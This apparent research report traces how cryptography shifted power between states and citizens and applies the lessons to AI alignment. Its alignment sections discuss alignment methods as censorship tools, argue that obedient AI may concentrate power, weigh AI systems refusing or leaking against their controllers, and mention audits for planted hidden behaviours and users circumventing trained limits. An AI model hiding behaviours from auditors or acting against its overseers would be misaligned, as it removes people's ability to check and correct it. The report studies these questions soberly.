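# What the history of cryptography shows about research and power, and how far it applies to AI alignment

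## The question and the background it needs

Cryptography is the study of methods for protecting communication against people who want to read it, alter it or forge it. For most of its history it belonged to armies, diplomats and spies. Since the 1970s it has also been an open academic field, and methods its researchers published now protect the private messages of billions of people. AI alignment is a much younger field, whose researchers look for ways to make artificial intelligence systems behave as someone specifies. Governments, companies and private citizens can all use what either field publishes, so the question for both is what decides whether states or citizens gain from the tools a research field produces.

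The history of cryptography can help answer this question because it provides half a century of mixed results. Ordinary people gained a means of private communication that states cannot easily break, but surveillance grew over the same decades. Rogaway (2015) wrote in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* that cryptography "rearranges power". Discussing whom this favours requires some vocabulary.

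### Encryption, keys and who can read what

Encryption scrambles a message so that the intended recipient can easily unscramble it and practically nobody else can. The readable version is called the plaintext, and the scrambled version is called the ciphertext. The recipient can unscramble the ciphertext because they have a key, a secret piece of information that works much like a password.

Until the 1970s the two sides needed copies of the same key, and somebody had to carry it safely from one to the other. An embassy can manage that, but two strangers can't. The numbers also get out of hand: if a thousand people all want to talk privately in pairs, they need 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 separate keys. Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed in a paper of 1976, gives each person a pair of keys instead. Each person publishes one key, like a telephone number,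 and keeps the other secret. A message that a sender scrambles with the published key opens only with the secret one. The thousand people now need a thousand pairs, and none of them has to meet first. (They do still need to know that a published key belongs to the person named beside it, and whoever runs the directory is in a position to lie.)

A message sent through a phone app goes from the sender to the company that runs the app, and from the company to the recipient. If the company can read the message, it can also hand it over to a government, lose it to a hacker or expose it to a nosy employee. End-to-end encryption prevents this by keeping the keys only on the communicating devices, so that the company carries ciphertext it cannot read. According to *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025), an outsider who sees the ciphertext and knows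 its length cannot guess any function of the content appreciably better than by guessing at random. The outsider therefore cannot learn whether the message contains a particular word, or even which letter it begins with.

The guarantee does not cover endpoints or metadata. An endpoint is the phone or computer on which somebody writes or reads the message. The message exists there as plaintext, so anyone who gets into the device can read it without breaking the encryption. Metadata is data about a communication other than its content, such as who contacted whom and when. The company generally has this information because it needs to know where to deliver messages. Sometimes just using an app is revealing. Knodel and colleagues give the example of an app popular mainly with one political community, whose users disclose their likely views by installing it.

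Governments that want to read encrypted data without the user's consent ask for exceptional access, a term for any arrangement that allows this. Under key escrow, a third party keeps a copy of the user's key. Client-side scanning uses software on the user's device to check content before encryption, so it doesn't need the key. A scanner that reports even a bare "match" to an outsider reveals something about the content, which the strict form of the guarantee forbids, although defenders of scanning can accurately say that nobody breaks the cipher. British law has a more open-ended instrument, the technical capability notice, which the civil liberties group Liberty (2026) describes as a secret order compelling a company to change its service so that the state can use its investigatory powers.

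### The crypto wars in brief

Disputes over whether states may restrict or weaken civilian encryption have recurred so often that people call them the crypto wars. They began in the 1970s, when academics such as Diffie and Hellman published the kind of work that intelligence agencies had kept to themselves, and some officials tried to stop them. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption and promoted key escrow through the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device announced in 1993. Clipper failed, and by 2000 Washington had relaxed most of the export rules. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents copied by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States. The documents revealed surveillance on a scale few outsiders had suspected. Messaging companies then extended end-to-end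 encryption to far more people, and governments renewed their requests for access. Britain demanded access to Apple's encrypted cloud backups in January 2025 and issued a narrower order, for British users only, that September, according to City AM's *UK orders Apple to give access to encrypted iCloud backups*. The government refused to say whether any order existed until the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed one in its ruling of 19 November 2026, *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). The hearing on the merits is due in 2027, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. The European Union has argued since 2022 over scanning messages for child sexual abuse material. By late November 2026 its negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption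 and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). But a proposal leaked on 1 December would drop the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to Netzpolitik's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026).

### What alignment methods do

The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous collections of it. Developers shape the models' behaviour at three points, which Ball and Hackemann (2026) describe in order in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*.

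Before training, developers filter the data, for instance by blocking whole websites or discarding pages with too many words from a list. Redoing this is expensive because the model must be trained again from the start, but filtering is thorough because the model can't supply on its own information that was never in its training data.

After this initial training, developers train the model further to change how it answers. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Other methods replace much of the human judging with written principles, which the model uses to critique and revise its own drafts. Developers can then change how the model behaves mostly by editing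 the principles and repeating the training. The changes persist, though determined users can sometimes get around them or remove them with further training.

Finally, while a model is running, developers can add hidden instructions to the start of every conversation and use separate filters to block forbidden questions or answers. These controls are cheap and quick to change, but superficial.

Ball and Hackemann, who count themselves among alignment researchers, say that all of these methods work the same way whatever their purpose. The technique that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a historical event. The methods are therefore dual use, meaning that they can serve both protective and harmful ends. This description is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how often anyone uses the methods harmfully and whether publishing them makes a difference.

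*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described AI safety research as the effort to make systems reliably achieve what "their designers and users intend" without unintended harm. Designers and users can want different things, however, so it matters whose wishes a system is supposed to follow. Intent alignment is the narrower goal of making a system try to do what a particular person or organisation wants. In practice this is usually the controller, whoever decides what the system is trained and instructed to do, which may be a developer or a state acting through one. A system aligned with human values in a wider sense would presumably have to refuse its developer sometimes. An intent-aligned system can do something dreadful that its controller wants and still be a complete technical success.

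### Why obedience might concentrate power

Anyone who rules a country or runs a large company depends on other people to carry out instructions. A secret police force needs officers, informers and clerks, and a censor's office needs readers. These people can refuse, stall, resign or talk to a journalist, so those in charge must keep enough of them willing. For example, the American cryptologic programme had about 35,000 employees in 2013, according to figures Rogaway cites, and a single contractor with access, Edward Snowden, exposed a large part of what it did.

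Replacing that staff with AI systems frees the ruler from depending on people only if the systems can do the work and will do it as told. General progress in AI makes them more capable, and progress in intent alignment makes them more obedient. If a system occasionally refuses, leaks information or strays from its task, the ruler still needs people to supervise it. If it never does, those people are no longer needed and can't ask for anything in return for their cooperation. Better alignment may therefore concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls the systems, even if no researcher intends it.

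The strength of this argument depends partly on how much of a check human refusal ever was. Rogaway, a critic of mass surveillance, observes that American companies never had trouble finding the hundreds of thousands of scientists and engineers who built weapons during the Cold War and after. If nearly everyone complies anyway, replacing people with obedient machines removes less of a check than the argument implies. But refusal can matter even when it is rare, as Snowden's case suggests.

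The number of controllers also matters. Obedience widens the lead of a government or company that is already far ahead, but when many rivals have systems of similar strength, it helps each of them and may hardly change their relative positions. Much also depends on overseers, the people outside the controller who check what a system does, such as auditors, regulators, courts, journalists and users. A controller is in a weaker position if they can discover its instructions.

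The opposing claim is that a system nobody can direct endangers everyone. If a highly capable system pursues something that no person asked for, citizens have no more say over it than rulers do. Unreliability does not dependably protect the public either. A censorship system that works badly still censors, but it blocks some things its owner would have allowed and misses some that its owner wanted blocked. Ball and Hackemann accept this side of the argument, since they consider alignment research necessary to prevent serious harm and reject any halt to it.

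The two claims are compatible, because alignment research could reduce the danger from AI systems that escape human direction while increasing the danger from the people who direct them. People can reasonably dispute the size of each effect, and whether researchers could design, publish and check their methods in ways that provide the protection but give less power to whoever controls the systems. The history of cryptography is relevant to that dispute because cryptographers faced similar choices, and the consequences have had time to appear.

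### What counts as a shift in power

In this report, a shift in power means a change in what one party can do to another who resists, or in how difficult or expensive it is to do.

Suppose a police force wants to read the messages of *n* people against their wishes. It spends roughly *F* + *c* × *n*, where *F* is the one-off cost of setting up access and *c* is the extra cost for each person. If the messaging company can read everything it carries, *c* is close to zero once the legal order and the technical connection are in place, so reading a million people's messages costs little more than reading ten people's. End-to-end encryption raises *c* because the police have to get into individual phones, which they can still easily afford to do for ten people but probably not for a million. Exceptional access lowers *c* again. The cost of collecting metadata may stay the same throughout, so one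 tool can shift power over one kind of act without affecting power over a closely related one.

The definition also applies to AI. One can ask how hard it is for a government to keep a popular chatbot silent about a subject, and how hard it is for an outsider to find out. But Ball and Hackemann worry about quiet manipulation of opinion as well as open refusal to answer, and people do not resist what they do not notice. "Resists" therefore has to include people who would object if they knew.

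Companies also stand between states and individuals, with interests of their own. Knodel and colleagues recall that large technology firms came to act as protectors over the past decade. Apple and Facebook won praise in 2016 for publicly refusing to build weaknesses into their encryption, which also made business sense. The researchers now see the incentives changing as companies add AI features and look for more human writing to train models on. A company's refusal can also leave its customers worse off. In February 2025, a month after the first British demand, Apple withdrew its most secure cloud storage option from the United Kingdom. Apple says it has never built a back door, but its British customers lost the stronger encryption.

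Companies have an even stronger position in AI. Someone who distrusts a messaging company can use encryption that the company cannot open, but the company that trains a language model chooses its data, principles and filters. Ball and Hackemann judge that developers have the most direct control over alignment. In their view, governments typically lack the means to build such models and act mainly through developers, using the force of law.

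### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence about who gained comes in several forms, and people often use one form to support a claim that needs another. A mathematical proof shows, under stated assumptions, what an eavesdropper with stated abilities cannot do. It does not show whether the phone used to type the message was secure, or who ended up with the key.

Historians can learn from archives and court records what officials wanted and how they argued for it, if the papers survive and someone has released them. The Apple ruling, for example, establishes that a notice exists, but the notice's terms are still secret, and the public account of them comes from people who briefed reporters.

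When researchers break a deployed system, they prove that it could be broken. This refutes a claim that the system was safe, but doesn't prove that a spy had already broken it. Official interception statistics count the cases that authorities report, so they are a poor guide to covert collection. Experiments can isolate a cause, but often in an artificial setting and over a short time. Statistical studies can cover whole populations in ordinary life, but the people and countries that adopt a privacy tool differ in many other ways from those that don't, which makes the tool's effect hard to isolate.

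The evidence on AI has similar gaps and covers far fewer years. A documented case of a state or company using an alignment method to censor proves that such use happens, but not how common it is. In some experiments, auditors look for a behaviour that researchers planted in a model. These experiments measure how well auditors find that behaviour with the access the researchers allowed them. A real controller with something to hide might allow much less.

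## What the mathematics protects, and who holds the key

Cryptographers traditionally use the names Alice and Bob for two people who want to talk privately. Suppose they have never met, and someone is recording everything they send each other. If Alice sends Bob a key, the eavesdropper gets it too. A procedure Diffie and Hellman published in 1976 lets them agree on a secret key anyway, and it is simple enough to work through on paper.

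### Agreeing on a secret in public

The procedure uses remainders. Dividing 30 by 23 leaves a remainder of 7, which mathematicians write as 30 mod 23 = 7. Young, in *Diffie-Hellman Key Exchange*, a set of university lecture slides, gives an example with small numbers:

1. Alice and Bob agree, in public, on the prime number 23 and the base 5.
2. Alice secretly picks 6. She works out 5⁶ = 15,625, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, which is 8.
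3. Bob secretly picks 15. He works out 5¹⁵ mod 23 and sends Alice the result, 19.
4. Alice raises Bob's 19 to the power of her own secret: 19⁶ mod 23 = 2.
5. Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power of his: 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2.

Both arrive at 2 because both have calculated 5 to the power 6 × 15, or 5⁹⁰, by different routes. They can now use 2 as the key for an ordinary cipher.

The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19. Multiplying the two messages doesn't help her, because 8 × 19 gives her 5²¹ and the key is 5⁹⁰. She needs one of the secrets, so she must work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8. Without the remainders this would be easy, since she could guess a power, see whether the result was too big or too small, and close in on the answer. But the successive powers of 5 leave remainders of 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and 8, which jump around, so she can't tell whether she is getting close. Mathematicians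 call this the discrete logarithm problem. With a prime as small as 23, she solves it in six tries.

At realistic sizes, Alice has far less work to do than someone trying to find her secret. She squares repeatedly, going from 5 to 5², 5⁴, 5⁸ and so on, and multiplies together the powers she needs, rather than multiplying by 5 each time. With a secret 100 digits long, she needs fewer than 700 multiplications, whereas someone guessing one secret at a time might need 10¹⁰⁰ attempts.

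The prime has to be very long because attackers have much better methods than trying every secret. Young says that with a prime of about 300 digits, the best known method would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. That now looks too optimistic. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, solved the problem for a prime of 795 bits (binary digits), or 240 ordinary digits, with significantly less computation than earlier records had led them to expect. In 2015, the researchers who discovered a weakness called Logjam had already estimated that a state could solve it for a prime of 1,024 bits, which is slightly over 300 digits. CS 161's *Diffie-Hellman key exchange*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, specifies a prime of 2,048 bits, or 617 digits. Alice and Bob can still do their part in a fraction of a second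 with a prime of that length.

Most of the attacker's work depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it once and reuse it against everyone who shares that prime. Rogaway advises designers to expect attacks like this, with one large computation followed by a small one for each victim. In the earlier formula for the cost of reading *n* people's messages, *F* is enormous but *c* is small, which suits a government that wants to read many people's messages.

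### What a longer key costs each side

Once Alice and Bob share a key, an eavesdropper can try to decrypt their messages with every possible key until one produces readable text. Each bit added to the key doubles the number of possibilities. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 72 quadrillion, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found one by such a search in less than three days. A 128-bit key is 72 bits longer, so searching for it takes 2⁷² (roughly 4.7 billion trillion) times as much work.

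Suppose an agency has a far better machine, which can try all 2⁵⁶ keys in one second. It would need 2⁷² seconds to try every 128-bit key, or about 150 trillion years, roughly ten thousand times the age of the universe. The user stores 16 bytes instead of 7. AES, the cipher most people now use without knowing it, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. With the longer key, the user's computer does about 40 per cent more work, and the searcher has 2¹²⁸ times as many keys to try.

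This is a defensive asymmetry, meaning that protecting something takes far less effort than attacking it. Few technologies have one so large. Rogaway quotes Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, on this point: "The universe believes in encryption." But the arithmetic compares the effort of encrypting a message with the effort of guessing its key, and a sensible attacker will look for something easier than guessing.

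### The conditions

Nobody has proved that the discrete logarithm problem is hard. A proof would also settle the most famous open question in computer science, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, so cryptographers don't expect one soon. They treat the discrete logarithm problem as hard because many capable people have looked for a fast method and none has published one. This is decent evidence, but it can't rule out a method that someone has found and kept secret.

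A large enough quantum computer could break Diffie-Hellman with a fast method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a machine that can do this at realistic key sizes, but an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and read them if one is built. A quantum computer would help much less in searching for the key of an ordinary cipher. The best known quantum method needs about 2⁶⁴ steps to find a 128-bit key, and doubling the key length restores the security margin. Signal and Apple's iMessage have already added key exchanges based on different mathematical problems, for which no fast quantum method is known.

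Alice also needs to know that the 19 really came from Bob. Suppose the company carrying their messages picks its own secret, 3, works out 5³ mod 23 = 10, and sends 10 to both of them in place of the real values. Alice then calculates 10⁶ mod 23 = 6 and Bob calculates 10¹⁵ mod 23 = 5. The company can calculate both keys, since 8³ mod 23 = 6 and 19³ mod 23 = 5. It decrypts each message, reads it, encrypts it again with the other key and passes it on, so everything appears to work. Alice and Bob can detect the deception only by comparing keys through some other channel, and messaging apps offer a code that two users can check in person to do this.

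Finally, the program has to do what its makers claim. Rogaway and two colleagues studied what happens when somebody secretly replaces an encryption program with a doctored one. Most ciphers use a fresh random number for each message, so that the same text doesn't produce the same ciphertext twice. A doctored program can choose numbers that gradually reveal the key to whoever planted the program but look random to everyone else. The researchers found that almost all the shared-key encryption schemes in use were easy to subvert secretly, although designers can easily build schemes that resist such attacks.

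### Ways around the encryption

Even if all these conditions hold, the endpoints are still exposed, because an intruder on a phone can copy the key. Rogaway describes a partial defence, making the key too big to steal unnoticed. It might be anywhere from megabytes to terabytes in size. Each time the phone encrypts something, it reads bits of the big key at random positions and turns them into a short, ordinary key. If a thief has already taken half as much information as the big key contains, each position still adds about 0.156 bits of uncertainty, so reading 820 positions gives the strength of a 128-bit key (820 × 0.156 ≈ 128). This helps against a thief who takes some data and leaves, but not against an intruder who stays on the phone and reads the screen.

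Metadata is also exposed. "We kill people based on metadata," said Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, in 2014. In 1981, the cryptographer David Chaum published a way to hide who is writing to whom. The sender wraps the message in several layers of encryption and sends it through a chain of relays. Each relay removes one layer, waits for a batch of messages, shuffles them and sends them on. Someone who watches the network, and even controls some of the relays, should be unable to match senders with recipients. The waiting makes the system slow, and it works best when different people in different countries run the relays. Rogaway complains that most academic cryptographers left this problem to others, although they could have treated it as rigorously as the problems they preferred.

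Police can also get around the mathematics by seizing a phone, and courts can order its owner to unlock it. *Cryptography and Collective Power*, Rosenbloom's 2024 essay on encryption and grassroots activism, describes forward secrecy as an invention that was supposed to help and often didn't. Forward secrecy prevents someone who steals a current key from decrypting earlier messages. But protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 and 2020 were more worried that the police would arrest them and read the old messages and contacts stored on their phones. Many chose Telegram, whose group chats lack end-to-end encryption, because it let them delete messages remotely. They also used Life360, an app for tracking relatives, to find out whether someone had been arrested. The account rests on interviews with only 11 protesters, but it clearly shows people accepting weaker encryption because the strength of the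 encryption wasn't their main concern.

Her other example is deniable encryption, which lets a user decrypt the same ciphertext into different plaintexts. In theory, a defendant can show the court a harmless plaintext. But the judge often already knows something about the real message, and a defendant who produces an unrelated shopping list may end up in more trouble.

### Whom each design favours

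The same cipher can also serve different people depending on the system around it. Rogaway asks whom each of several designs helps. He believes ordinary encryption tends to help ordinary people, because it is cheap, easy to share and strong enough to keep out a state, and because individuals can refuse to use versions with a back door. He admits refusing may be difficult for people without technical skills.

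The tendency disappears when someone else controls the key. Under key escrow, a third party holds a copy of the key, which gives governments a way to decrypt the data. With copy protection, a film company sends a customer an encrypted film, and the key is inside her own player or computer, where she has no realistic way to reach it. She can watch the film, but only on the company's terms.

Rogaway argues that designers have to work hard to make encryption serve the powerful, and that they often fail. His examples are the Clipper chip and "trusted computing", an industry effort to put sealed chips of this kind into ordinary computers. He concedes that scrambling DVDs worked reasonably well for the studios. His argument is weaker now, because streaming services routinely encrypt their films and most customers don't seem to mind.

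#### Identity-based encryption

Identity-based encryption uses Bob's email address as his public key, so Alice doesn't have to look one up. Bob can't choose the matching secret key himself, so he gets it from an authority that derives it from his address and a master key. The authority can derive the secret key for any address, including those nobody has registered yet. Rogaway points out that this is key escrow built into the mathematics, and that it gives governments a single target to subpoena or hack. He also notes that research papers call the authority a "private key generator", which makes it sound like software.

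He replies to this himself in a footnote crediting Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin, who published a provably secure version of the scheme. Several offices can share the master key so that none of them ever has all of it. Using the numbers from the Diffie-Hellman example, suppose the master key is 6 and a public rule turns Bob's address into the number 5, so that his secret key is 5⁶ mod 23 = 8. Two offices split this master key, one holding 2 and the other 4. The first sends Bob 5² mod 23 = 2, the second sends him 5⁴ mod 23 = 4, and Bob multiplies them to get 8. With numbers of realistic size, neither office could work out his key alone.

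The split is an improvement if the offices are independent. If they all answer to the same court, one order can cover them all. Bob also still has to ask the offices for his key, and they can refuse.

#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about one member. Usually, an organisation collects everyone's data and adds random noise to each answer it gives out. The definition compares two databases that differ only in one person's record. The probability of getting any given answer from one database can be at most e^ε times the probability of getting it from the other, where ε is a number the organisation chooses. If ε is 0.1, one person's participation can make an answer at most about 10.5 per cent more likely.

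Rogaway objects that this casts the organisation as the good guy and the people querying its database as the threat. Judging by past breaches, he thinks the main danger comes from the organisation and from anyone who gets hold of the whole database, including thieves and secret government programmes. He adds that the definition covers harm only to individuals, though privacy violations can hurt whole communities, and that it rests on the assumption that somebody should be collecting the data.

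He put these criticisms to Ilya Mironov, an expert in the field, who replied that the roles in the definition needn't match those in real life. For example, a company can treat its own analysts as the adversary and make them work through an interface that adds noise. Differential privacy also has a local version, in which people keep their true data to themselves.

A survey with a coin shows how the local version can work. Each person secretly tosses the coin. On heads they answer a yes-or-no question truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. People whose true answer is yes therefore say yes three times in four, and the rest say yes one time in four. No single answer proves much, but the surveyor can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes. If 40 per cent say yes, the true figure is about 30 per cent.

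Rogaway accepted all of this and said it didn't change his mind. He predicted that efficiency, habit, money and the authorities' wish to have the data would almost always lead to a central database. The arithmetic supports him on efficiency. In a survey of a million people, the coin method typically misses the true count by nearly 900. An organisation that holds all the true answers can offer the same formal guarantee (ε of about 1.1) with a typical error of one or two.

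His prediction was still too strong. Google had begun collecting some statistics from its Chrome browser with the local version in 2014, and Apple did the same with some iPhone data from 2016. But the United States Census Bureau already held everyone's answers when it added noise to the results of the 2020 census. Mironov was right that the definition allows either arrangement, but the people described in the data usually can't choose between them.

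#### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. The two offices in the earlier example illustrate the idea. They hid the secrets 2 and 4 as powers of 5 and sent Bob the results, 5² mod 23 = 2 and 5⁴ mod 23 = 4. Without knowing either secret, anyone can multiply these two messages to get 8, which hides the sum of the secrets, 6, in the same way (5⁶ mod 23 = 8). Fully homomorphic encryption allows any calculation on encrypted data. Craig Gentry published the first workable construction in 2009. A customer could in principle store encrypted files with a cloud company, have it search or process them, and receive an encrypted answer that only the customer can open.

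In 2015, Rogaway refused to count this apparent gain for the customer. He thought it quite speculative whether the method would ever become practical, and preferred to judge the effects that pursuing it was already having. In his view, the pursuit was misleading the public about the state of privacy, diverting money and young researchers from more useful work, and providing cover for intelligence agencies. He cites a 2014 interview in which Dan Kaufman of DARPA, the American military research agency, imagined the government collecting everybody's data in encrypted form, searching it for suspects, and asking a court to help unlock only the records that matched. Rogaway called this nonsense, partly because Kaufman never made clear who would hold which key.

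His doubts about usefulness have not held up for small tasks. Microsoft's Edge browser uses homomorphic encryption to check whether a user's saved passwords appear in lists of stolen ones. Apple brought it to iPhones in 2024. A phone can look up an unknown caller without revealing the number to the server, and the Photos app can send Apple an encrypted numerical description of part of a picture, which Apple's servers compare with a collection of landmarks without decrypting it. These lookups need only a limited number of calculation steps. Running ordinary programs on encrypted data is still far slower in 2026 than running them on plaintext, so the general-purpose private cloud that excited people in 2009 has not arrived.

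The deployments are less informative about Rogaway's political doubts. They do keep the user's query from the company, which is useful. But Apple switched the landmark feature on by default, and some users complained that nobody had asked them before their phones sent out information derived from their photographs. Apple couldn't read the information, but it had decided for users that their phones would send it.

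#### Breaking codes

Rogaway thinks that whether codebreaking helps the powerful depends on who does it. Academics publish their attacks so that people can stop using weak systems. A 2001 paper by Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir began a series of attacks on WEP, the encryption in early Wi-Fi networks, and the industry replaced it with something better. An intelligence agency that finds the same weakness may keep it secret and use it. His distinction seems right over the long run, although a published attack also helps criminals until people update their equipment, which some never do.

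### Does the benefit reach everyone?

Rogaway's question about each design also applies to the whole field. In a 2020 lecture at the field's leading conference, Seny Kamara, a cryptographer at Brown University, asked who benefits from cryptography. He says in the slides, *Crypto for the People*, that AES alone has added $250 billion to the American economy, but he complains that the benefits go mainly to companies and governments. Cryptographers often assume that industry and the state will adopt their work and that ordinary people will eventually benefit. Kamara replies that large technology companies have a poor record on privacy and that their users are often not their customers, while agencies such as the FBI and NSA use money and political influence to weaken privacy. He describes academia as roughly a free research laboratory for corporations.

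His main historical example is Operation Vula, a secret campaign by the African National Congress against apartheid in the 1980s. Activists in South Africa needed to communicate with leaders in exile, at a time when owning a computer was suspicious. They encrypted a message on a computer in a safe house, converted the ciphertext into sound and recorded it on a small tape recorder. They then played the tape from a public telephone to an answering machine in London, and the recipients rang the machine from another public telephone to collect the message. Rosenbloom adds that the noise of dropping coins corrupted the recordings, so the activists added error correction and later switched to phone cards. The system ran undetected into the early 1990s and carried messages to and from Nelson Mandela in prison.

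Tim Jenkin, who developed it, had looked for help in the research literature and found "an arcane science for bored mathematicians". Kamara takes this as evidence that academics neglect the people who need them most. But the episode can also be read more favourably. Jenkin said that he had also picked up a few tricks, and he needed no licence, company or expert to use them, nor could anyone stop him. Most of his difficulties, such as the coins, had little to do with the cipher.

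Kamara also wants researchers to start from the problems of people with little power. He discusses CalGang, a Californian police database of about 88,000 suspected gang members, 85 per cent of them Black or Latino men. People can lose bail, housing or a job because they are listed. Auditors who reviewed 100 entries in 2015 found that 13 of the people should not have been listed and that 131 of the 563 pieces of evidence had no support. The database also contained 42 entries for babies under one year old. At present the public has to trust the police to delete records. With four colleagues, Kamara designed a database whose records erase themselves after a set time, even if somebody tries to preserve them, unless a judge authorises keeping them. He described the prototype as slow and incomplete, and said that the police would never adopt it voluntarily, although a court might make them.

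Rogaway is uneasy about research like this, which assumes that the authorities will collect data and tries to limit its misuse. He thinks the collection itself is wrong, and that such research may help officials defend it. One of his examples is an earlier paper by Kamara on the NSA's telephone records. The two men want similar things and disagree mostly about whether anyone can prevent the collection. People already listed in CalGang would probably prefer a database that deletes old records.

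Rosenbloom takes the criticism further, writing that cryptography has "the potential" to rearrange power, a deliberately weaker claim than Rogaway's, and that the field mostly leaves power where it is. Protocols usually define trust and ownership for a single person with a single device. This suits a company that sells subscriptions to individuals, but activists share equipment, vouch for each other in person and sometimes keep information even from members they trust, so that an arrest reveals less. She proposes tools that a group can own together, with access rules that the group sets and hides from the server. She also wants researchers to test their work on old phones and unreliable connections instead of the latest processors. The essay supports these proposals with case studies rather than trials, but it does identify people for whom a mathematically excellent tool may be of little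 use.

### Three questions to ask of a tool

These arguments suggest three questions for judging whether a tool is likely to shift power towards ordinary people: who holds the key, whom people have to trust, and whether one person can use the tool without permission. If a design has no key in the strict sense, the first question becomes who holds whatever gives access to the readable data.

| Design | Who holds the key? | Whom do people have to trust? | Can one person use it without permission? |
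|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | The people communicating | The makers of the software and whoever vouches for the public keys | Yes, if the other person has it too |
| Key escrow | The user and a third party | The third party and anyone able to compel or hack it | No, the copy is a condition of use |
| Copy protection | The seller, inside the customer's device | The seller | No |
| Identity-based encryption | The user and the authority | The authority, or enough of the offices that share its master key | No, the authority issues the keys |
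| Differential privacy, central version | The organisation holds the true data | The organisation | No |
| Differential privacy, local version | Each person keeps the true data | The makers of the software that adds the noise | Partly: useful statistics need many participants |
| Homomorphic lookup | The user | The makers of the software and, for a correct answer, the company | No, a company has to offer the service |

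Homomorphic lookups and end-to-end encryption both leave the key with the user, but they can differ in whether the user needs a company's permission to keep using them. A homomorphic lookup works only while a company chooses to run the server. Two people with copies of a free encryption program can keep using it after its author goes out of business, as long as their devices still run it.

Rosenbloom's objection applies to the same question, because asking about one person ignores people who can only protect themselves as a group. The Hong Kong protesters would have rated Telegram's group chats poorly on who holds the key, but they had sensible reasons for using them. The test also doesn't cover metadata or an intruder who already has access to the phone.

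What a tool protects and who holds the keys can also change after people have come to rely on it. Apple's British customers, for example, lost the option of holding the only keys to their cloud backups, although nobody had broken the encryption.

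## Archives and court records on secrecy and publication, 1970 to 2000

People can hold their own keys only if someone has told them how to make them. In the 1970s, two groups independently worked out public-key cryptography. A group in British intelligence kept the discovery secret until 1997, while a group at American universities published from 1976. Comparing them is as close to an experiment on publication as historians usually get, although the groups also differed in other ways.

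### One discovery, made twice

James Ellis worked for Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British counterpart of the NSA. In the 1960s the armed forces had to manage vast numbers of secret keys, and everybody assumed this was unavoidable. Ellis says in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he assumed so too until he came across a wartime report from the Bell telephone company. Its unknown author had proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver knew what he had added and could subtract it. The idea was impractical, but it needed no shared secret, because the receiver helped to hide the message. In bed one night, Ellis asked himself whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and within a few minutes he had proved that it could. He wrote up the proof in January 1970.

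The proof relied on look-up tables far too large for anyone to build. Ellis considered himself weak at number theory and left the search for a practical method to others. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. With small numbers, it works like this:

1. Bob picks two primes, 5 and 7, multiplies them and sends Alice the result, 35.
2. Alice's message is the number 3. She works out 3³⁵ mod 35 and sends Bob the answer, 12.
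3. Bob works out (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24. He then looks for a number that, multiplied by 35 and divided by 24, leaves a remainder of 1. He finds 11, because 35 × 11 = 385 = 16 × 24 + 1.
4. Bob works out 12¹¹ mod 35 and gets 3.

The eavesdropper has seen 35 and 12, but she needs the 11. To find it, she has to factor 35 into 5 and 7. That is easy here, but no one has publicly shown that today's computers can do it when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

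Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described almost the same method as Cocks in April 1977. Their version, now called RSA after their initials, lets Bob choose the power to which Alice raises her message, whereas Cocks always used the published product as the power. A third GCHQ employee, Malcolm Williamson, found the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman at Stanford later published.

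| Discovery | First paper inside GCHQ | First public paper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy without a shared key is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | About 6½ years |
| Encryption with the product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

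The last gap is probably understated, because Ellis says Williamson had the idea long before he wrote it up. Ellis's account is the only evidence for this.

GCHQ put Ellis's history on the internet in December 1997, a few days after he died (Schneier, 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). Other sources support GCHQ's claim to have invented public key cryptography first, which would otherwise deserve some suspicion because it came 20 years late from an agency that holds all the papers. An NSA employee had already written in Cryptolog (1994), the NSA's internal magazine, that Cocks thought of RSA first, building on Ellis, and that this "poorly kept secret" was still confidential. He had no obvious reason to flatter the British in a magazine outsiders couldn't read. Diffie accepted that the inventions were parallel (Times Higher Education, *Going to war over prime numbers*), and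 GCHQ later released two of Ellis's papers from 1970 (The Aperiodical, *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*).

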